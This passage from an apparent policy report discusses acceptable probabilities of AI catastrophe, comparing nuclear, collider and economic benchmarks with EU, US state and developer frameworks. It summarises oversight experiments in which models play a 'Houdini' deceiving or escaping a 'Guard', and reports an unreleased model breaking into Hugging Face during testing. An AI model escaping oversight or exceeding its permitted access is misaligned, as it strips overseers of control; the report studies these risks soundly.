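The comparison also sets an annual nuclear limit against extinction estimates that cover the whole development of AI and have no stated end date. Spread evenly over ten years, risks of 10% and 70% would be roughly 105,000 and 1.1 million times the annual limit. These ratios also depend on which nuclear limit he uses, since the American benchmark for core damage is a thousand times higher than his.

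A meltdown is also much less severe than extinction. Russell allowed for this in an earlier interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He argued that if one in ten million a year is acceptable for a meltdown, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He did not show how he arrived at a limit 10 to 100 times stricter. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, the limit for extinction would have to be eight million times stricter to allow the same expected number of deaths.

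None of this removes the gap that Russell points to. If the companies' estimates are even roughly right, they are at least 100,000 times higher than any limit he has named. He also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, not just for extinction.

### Tegmark's calculation and Compton's limit

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants developers, before building superintelligent AI, to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He and his students call this probability the Compton constant, but they propose no value above which developers would have to stop.

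Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and took a first step towards such a calculation. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving or escaping it. In one game the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program, and in another it plays an AI trying to break out of a company. They used the results to estimate how well a chain of models, each overseeing the next, could control a much stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every link holds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link.

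"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures the gap between the first Guard (the overseer) and the final Houdini (the AI being overseen) in Elo points, the chess rating system. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker chess player would lose about ten games in eleven, oversight succeeded in 9.4% of cases in an escape game and 51.7% in a debating game, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The paper includes the caveat that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, so these results are not forecasts. PC Gamer reported that co-author Max Tegmark's calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, but four simple games could not support that figure.

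More useful for an annual threshold is the paper's formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt to control a new system fails with probability p, and there is one attempt every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With p at 10% and one attempt a year, the chance falls to one half after 6.6 years. For it to take 1,000 years, p would have to be below about 0.07%, or below 0.02% with four attempts a year.

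The constant is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped direct the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 his colleague Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton about this in 1959. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck reported that Compton would have refused to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower.

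Later accounts differ even on the figure of three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million, which is nine times lower. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000, which is ten times higher, and call the story apocryphal.

It is also unclear where any such number could have come from. Kent found no estimate of the probability in the technical report on the danger, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, and no results from which to derive one. They argued that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, but they mentioned a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work.

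Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe's view that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The article also casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say what Buck reported, because he apparently never corrected Buck's account. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that Buck had misunderstood.

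The story is therefore poor evidence that anyone carefully judged three in a million to be acceptable. At most, it records one man's view of a single test during a world war. The physicists were reassured by an argument that the feared reaction could not sustain itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents the physicists' investigation as a model for AI, but AI researchers have no comparable law of nature they can use to show that a system can't escape control.

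### How small a chance of destroying the Earth is small enough?

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The main worry was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might convert ordinary nuclei into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to assess the danger, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" every proposed mechanism.

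They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this they derived upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years, ranging from 2×10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ depending on the assumptions. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars to derive a main bound of 2×10⁻⁸. They called the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt" in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*

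Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that nobody had asked how small the probability needed to be. He multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected deaths: 120 for a risk of 2×10⁻⁸ and 60,000 for a risk of 10⁻⁵. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that anyone averse to large losses should find a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone at least as bad.

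He then derived a limit from existing policy. British guidelines on radioactive waste required operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 10⁻⁶ a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths when six billion people are at risk gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6×10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

This limit is based only on people now alive. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived a hundred years, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population. Counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

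Kent criticised the bounds without claiming that the collider was dangerous. An upper bound is consistent with a true risk of zero, which is what accepted theory implied. But the physicists had presented the bounds alone as sufficient reassurance. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven group said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent criticised it, and declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

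Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, discussed a looser standard called the "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

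Limits this low are also hard to demonstrate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. An equally reliable argument could meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻¹².

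RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected bound on the risk was still less than 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent safety arguments, so that if one fails, another may still hold.

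### Growth against survival

Kent's limits leave out any benefit from taking the risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the benefit central. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year and carries a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level c. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of life worth 6%. As people grow richer, v rises, and they should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

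How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which relates well-being to consumption. Jones uses a standard form:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

The constant ū makes living better than dying. The parameter γ measures the function's curvature, so a larger γ means that the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. With γ = 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the risk accumulates to 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, society should stop after 2.4 years and accept a total risk of about 2%.

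These results are sensitive to δ. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, an average American should refuse to use the AI at all, even with γ = 1. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up".

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society adopts AI if expected welfare with it, after allowing for the chance of extinction, exceeds welfare without it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting:

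| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% risk, because utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale the ceiling is 7, and an average American is already at 6. Ordinary growth would close half of the remaining gap, once future years are discounted, so AI would add only 0.5, which is 7.1% of 7.

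Longer lives change the result much more, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people with γ = 2 should then accept a 29% risk of extinction for 10% growth.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In his main example, spending can remove at most half of a 1% extinction risk that would materialise in ten years. The best policy in that example is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

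Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across ten million simulations with different assumptions. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. None of these figures includes any value for future generations. The approach resembles Britain's ALARP duty but sets no upper limit on the remaining risk.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Applying each number to a world of eight billion people puts them on a common scale:

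| Source of the number | Highest acceptable extinction risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ a year | 8 a year |
| Russell | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year | 8 to 80 a year |
| Compton, as Kent reports it | 3×10⁻⁶, once | 24,000 |
| Jones, γ = 3, 10% growth | 1.9%, once | 152 million |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth and half the death rate | 29%, once | 2.3 billion |

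Most of the difference between Kent's and Jones's numbers comes from how they treat the benefits of AI. Kent borrows a standard for waste sites, where operators can often reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost. Jones assumes that AI would bring faster economic growth than the United States has ever sustained, and that society must either accept AI with its risk or do without it.

Whether concern for future generations lowers the acceptable risk depends on the model. Such concern makes Kent's limit ten million times stricter. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

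### Are such percentages unscientific?

In an AFP report carried by Gulf News, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, people should examine how a catastrophe could actually happen, and the assumptions behind figures that only seem precise. Extinction is also the wrong standard for safety, according to the essay, since a nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending humanity.

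This objection is strong against the estimates that Russell compares with his limit. It also weakens Jones's first model, because nobody today can tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, and with γ = 1 that difference switches the model's right policy from forty years of AI to none. But the objection doesn't show that the limits themselves are wrong. A regulator can decide that a one in a million chance of catastrophe is too high before anyone knows how to measure it. Without a measurement, though, it can't check whether a developer complies, so it would have to either refuse permission or rely on indirect evidence.

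Homeland Security Newswire's article raises a related worry that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. That is a fair criticism of arguments that treat extinction as infinitely bad. Jones's spending model gives each life a finite value, so its recommended spending can be zero when the risk is low and hard to reduce.

### Who may decide?

Even a perfect estimate would not determine how much risk is acceptable because, as Kent writes, "politics do not form a subset of mathematics." He objected to a system in which the head of a laboratory chose the scientists, who then applied their own standards. He wanted acceptable limits agreed before an experiment was proposed, and a debate that included experts with no stake in it. AI developers have an even larger stake. Russell told Fortune (2026) that the heads of the main companies want to disarm but can't do so alone,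 because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

Jones's model illustrates why the choice of a limit is political. With γ = 2, an average American should refuse an AI that adds 10% a year to consumption at a 2% yearly risk of extinction. A person with the same preferences who lives on half as much should use it for about five years and accept a total risk of roughly 10%. Extinction would affect both, so any single limit conflicts with what one of them should choose.

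Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments should base catastrophe policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They say that giving great weight to future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Under cost-benefit analysis, a government could not adopt Kent's 10⁻²², but it could still spend far more on prevention than governments do now.

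A more radical objection is that nobody may impose any extinction risk on people who have not agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Unlike the passenger, the world's population has no opportunity to refuse an AI project.

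Taken literally, a ban on any positive risk would forbid almost everything. Ord and colleagues address the objection that nobody can prove even dropping a pencil is perfectly safe, arguing that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. Advanced AI is different because many of its developers describe mechanisms by which it could cause disaster. A weaker version of the consent principle relies on what people would accept if asked. Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluation group METR, expects the world to refuse to take "whole number percentage risks" to get AI's benefits sooner, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. That would rule out every figure in Jones's table, but it gives no reason to choose 10⁻⁸ over 10⁻³.

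### What a strict limit would cost

A strict limit could also lead to deaths, if it delayed an AI that would cure diseases. When AI halves the death rate in Jones's model, it saves 0.5% of the population each year. A year's delay therefore prevents more expected deaths among people now alive than it allows if it lowers the one-off risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. This comparison overstates the harm of delay, because many of those who die in any year are old, while extinction would kill people of every age.

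Jones's table compares using AI now with never using it, so it omits the option of waiting. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Tom Houlden's follow-up, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the possibility of a pause, and in its corrected code a pause is optimal in some cases.

By the same arithmetic, once the one-off risk is below 0.5%, waiting another year would lead to more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the risk entirely. Russell's limits are hundreds of thousands of times lower. To defend them against someone who expects AI to save this many lives, he would need a further reason, such as the value of future generations or the lack of consent.

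## What do laws and regulators require?

None of the main laws and official codes on advanced AI sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. They do set other numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, while laws in California, New York and Illinois apply above 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state laws count an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers described likelihood with words such as "acceptable" and "material", and mostly left developers to decide what these mean.

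Voluntary guidance is no more specific. The US standards agency NIST recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues note that it gives little advice on how to do so.

### The EU's procedure, step by step

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models (the companies that place them on the EU market) to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm but sets no limit on either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not prove that a provider has obeyed the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to complete a procedure before they release a model.

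A provider first identifies the risks the model could pose and writes scenarios of how each might lead to harm. It then collects evidence, for example by testing the model, reviewing past incidents and interviewing experts, and works out the ways the harm could happen.

Next, the provider must estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be numerical, but the Code also allows a verbal score such as "moderate", or a matrix that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Its example of a quantitative estimate, "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage", uses placeholders instead of actual values.

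The provider then compares the model with a set of risk tiers that it defines. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present level. The provider may add risk estimates to the definitions but does not have to. For risks that the Code does not itself specify, the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In METR's template for the Code's third draft, the example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence is a model that can carry out certain cyberattacks autonomously. A developer considers the probability of harm, among other things, when it chooses the tier, but the tier does not include a probability.

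The comparison must include a safety margin for three kinds of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out everything it can do, and users may find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Suppose a provider sets a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year and estimates the risk at 3×10⁻⁵. Multiplying the estimate by three as a margin gives 9×10⁻⁵, so the model passes, but multiplying it by five gives 1.5×10⁻⁴, so the model fails.

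Finally, the provider decides whether each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. It may proceed if they are; otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

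The Code requires a provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, for instance as a range of dates or a probability distribution. But the provider can describe the chance of a catastrophe in one word.

### Who sets the tiers, and what the Commission can enforce

Each provider sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, so two providers could both follow the Code's procedure correctly with limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that defining the tiers in advance stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But the Code lets a provider revise its framework if it records how and why, and gives the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days.

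The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to the Act's general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission could reject a provider's claim that its risk is acceptable, but it would have to argue each case on the evidence, because neither the Act nor the Code sets an upper limit on risk. The British system of safety cases is similar but does set such a limit.

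Judging cases one by one takes many skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

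### Three American state laws

California acted first, in September 2025. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did one of three things:

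- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same words.

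The shared definition settles several questions that any AI threshold must answer. A model can count as a cause even if the harm might have happened without it, because a material contribution is enough. A thousand small ransomware attacks do not count unless they form a single incident. The baseline is a world without modern AI, because the laws exclude risk from information only if it is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a competitor's model provides the same information. The EU Code takes the opposite approach to its security requirements, which it waives for any model less capable than one the public can already download.

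The three laws require large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers must follow that framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. None of the laws requires a developer to withhold a model because its risk is too high. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) observed that a July 2025 draft of the California bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks. A developer could estimate a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, publish the figure and release the model legally, if its own framework allowed this.

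The laws differ more in how the states check on developers:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for most duties, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
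| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

All three also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also encourages them to write vague ones, because a promise to "consider" the risk is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a probability of 10⁻⁵.

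Illinois is the first American state to require audits of AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California's legislators considered an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis by the same Assembly committee. The Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. It does not have to estimate the risk or say whether the risk is acceptable. If a developer's framework contained a probability limit, the auditor could confirm that the company had made the required estimate and acted on it, even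 if the estimate was badly wrong.

### What "foreseeable and material" leaves open

The three laws define neither "foreseeable" nor "material". A risk might be material because it is likely enough or because its expected harm is large enough, and these two readings can lead to different rankings of models. Suppose one model has a 10⁻³ annual chance of causing an incident with 60 deaths, and another has a 10⁻⁶ annual chance of causing one with ten million. The first incident is a thousand times more likely, but the second model's expected death toll is more than 160 times as high, at 10 a year against 0.06.

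The definition also doesn't specify a period. A risk of 10⁻⁴ a year comes to about 0.2% over twenty years, so a developer could call the yearly figure immaterial while a court found the longer one material. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers that a competent developer could not have anticipated, however likely they were. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which sounds like a lower bar but is just as hard to convert into a number.

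Because the laws do not forbid any level of risk, the wording mainly affects what developers must assess and disclose. A company that considers a one-in-10,000 risk immaterial could leave it out of its published assessments. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might not prohibit this omission, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Routine revisions are also unlikely to close this gap. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to three of SB 53's definitions every year, but those definitions determine which models and companies the law covers, not what counts as "catastrophic risk".

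These laws refer to "material" risk without giving a number, while the British criterion sets a limit of one in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The severity thresholds are similar, but California's SB 53 also counts serious injuries and property damage. An incident that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would count under SB 53 but not under the British criterion, as would a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 deaths.

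If California adopted the British frequency as well, it would still have to decide what the limit applied to. Five developers, each with an annual risk of one in 5,000, would together cause about one such incident every 1,000 years. If the limit applied to each model instead, and the developers had twenty models in total, it would allow about one every 250 years.

### From Seoul to the Manchester Compact

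The most explicit promise to stop developing or deploying a model that is too risky is voluntary. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it chose them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds. Companies can define thresholds by "estimates of risk", so an annual probability would qualify, but they can also use model capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which the model is used. The commitments suggest no value for any of these.

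At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. As described there, these are closer to capability thresholds, since the nations would agree on when "model capabilities" could pose severe risks without safeguards.

The proposals of late 2026 set no shared probability threshold either. On 9 November, France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies have backed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta have not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that participants will build a common framework for assessing and managing risk and plan to publish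 test results in standard formats, and that developers promise to create ways to shut down their systems. None of these reported commitments sets a maximum probability for a catastrophe. The French announcement also lacked a timetable and penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit. None of them mentions likelihood. The letter from Britain's AI Security Institute that Burnham cited describes likelihood only in words, such as "could", which a reader might take to mean 5% or 50%. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,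 calls for global action* quotes the institute as believing, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and these could be more precise. American support is doubtful. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

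### Should regulators set the number now?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, although they encourage companies to start experimenting with their own. A developer earns the profits from a risky release while the public bears much of the risk, so the developer may differ from everyone else on how much risk is acceptable. Under a common limit, safety spending would also go where the risk is highest, and developers could choose their own methods. That freedom matters because a rule that mandates a particular AI safeguard may soon be out of date.

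The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a federal law that goes beyond disclosure. The law would bar developers from releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risks" and let agencies set binding standards. This would give the government grounds to block a release, which the state laws do not, though "unreasonable" is no more exact than "material".

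The case for waiting is that risk estimates are still unreliable and that, as Koessler and colleagues warn, a limit would reward developers for reporting low ones. If two developers have equally dangerous models, but one reports an annual risk of 10⁻³ and the other 10⁻⁵, a binding limit of 10⁻⁴ would stop only the more candid developer. To prevent this, a regulator would need enough expertise to challenge both figures, which few governments have. WSOC-TV reports that the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

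This is a good reason not to make a number binding yet, but a weaker reason for letting developers choose it, because they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public will accept. Estimates are also unlikely to improve quickly while a provider can satisfy the EU Code by using the word "moderate" instead of a number.

The AI Office could publish a non-binding benchmark probability, as American nuclear regulators did for core damage, and ask providers to explain how their capability tiers would keep the risk below it. The Code already requires providers to justify why their tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, so the AI Office would only have to define "acceptable" numerically.

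## What have AI developers committed to?

Under the EU Code and the American state laws, developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, but none is known to limit the annual probability of a catastrophe. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) reviewed the versions of all five that were current in early 2025 and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept. Newer documents from Anthropic and OpenAI don't give a figure either. They set thresholds for what a model can do and describe the remaining risk in words such as "acceptable".

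### What triggers action, and who decides

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds:

- a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons
- a model that can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones
- an AI system with enough access and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely
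- models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research

At the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not define "significantly". If a model raises the annual probability of an attack from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, one assessor could call the tenfold increase significant, while another could dismiss the added risk as tiny.

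Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether to proceed. If that decision relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' models, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

Anthropic declared the research threshold met in a prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, "based on what we expect from future models", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by July. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development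 and outside review of its risk reports, but does not generally require it to stop development.

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to such harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. Systems with High capability need safeguards, but according to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

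OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and follows the state laws in its definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. But the tiers it uses to make this decision contain no probabilities. They describe abilities, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI describes its final judgement as "holistic".

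OpenAI has acted on a threshold without proof that a model had crossed it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A capability threshold offers little protection if the developer underestimates the model's capabilities.

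OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that may review these decisions and a board committee that may oversee them. The company also wants safety cases for training runs, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star".

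Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company looks for the main foreseeable paths to such harm and identifies the minimum capabilities each one requires. It runs early-warning tests to flag models that might reach a level before the next round of testing. A corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached a misuse level. Meta also starts from scenarios and works out which capabilities an attacker would need.

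Collman and colleagues object that there may be no single minimum set of capabilities. A model might enable someone to develop a pathogen through deep knowledge of biology, or through a general ability to learn new skills and plan. Developers could also overlook a path to harm. Even so, Collman and colleagues considered Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks stronger than those of OpenAI, Meta and xAI (xAI's was still a draft).

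### Numbers that do not limit the probability of harm

The frameworks do contain numbers, but these measure other things:

| Number | Whose framework | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | OpenAI | Severity of a single incident |
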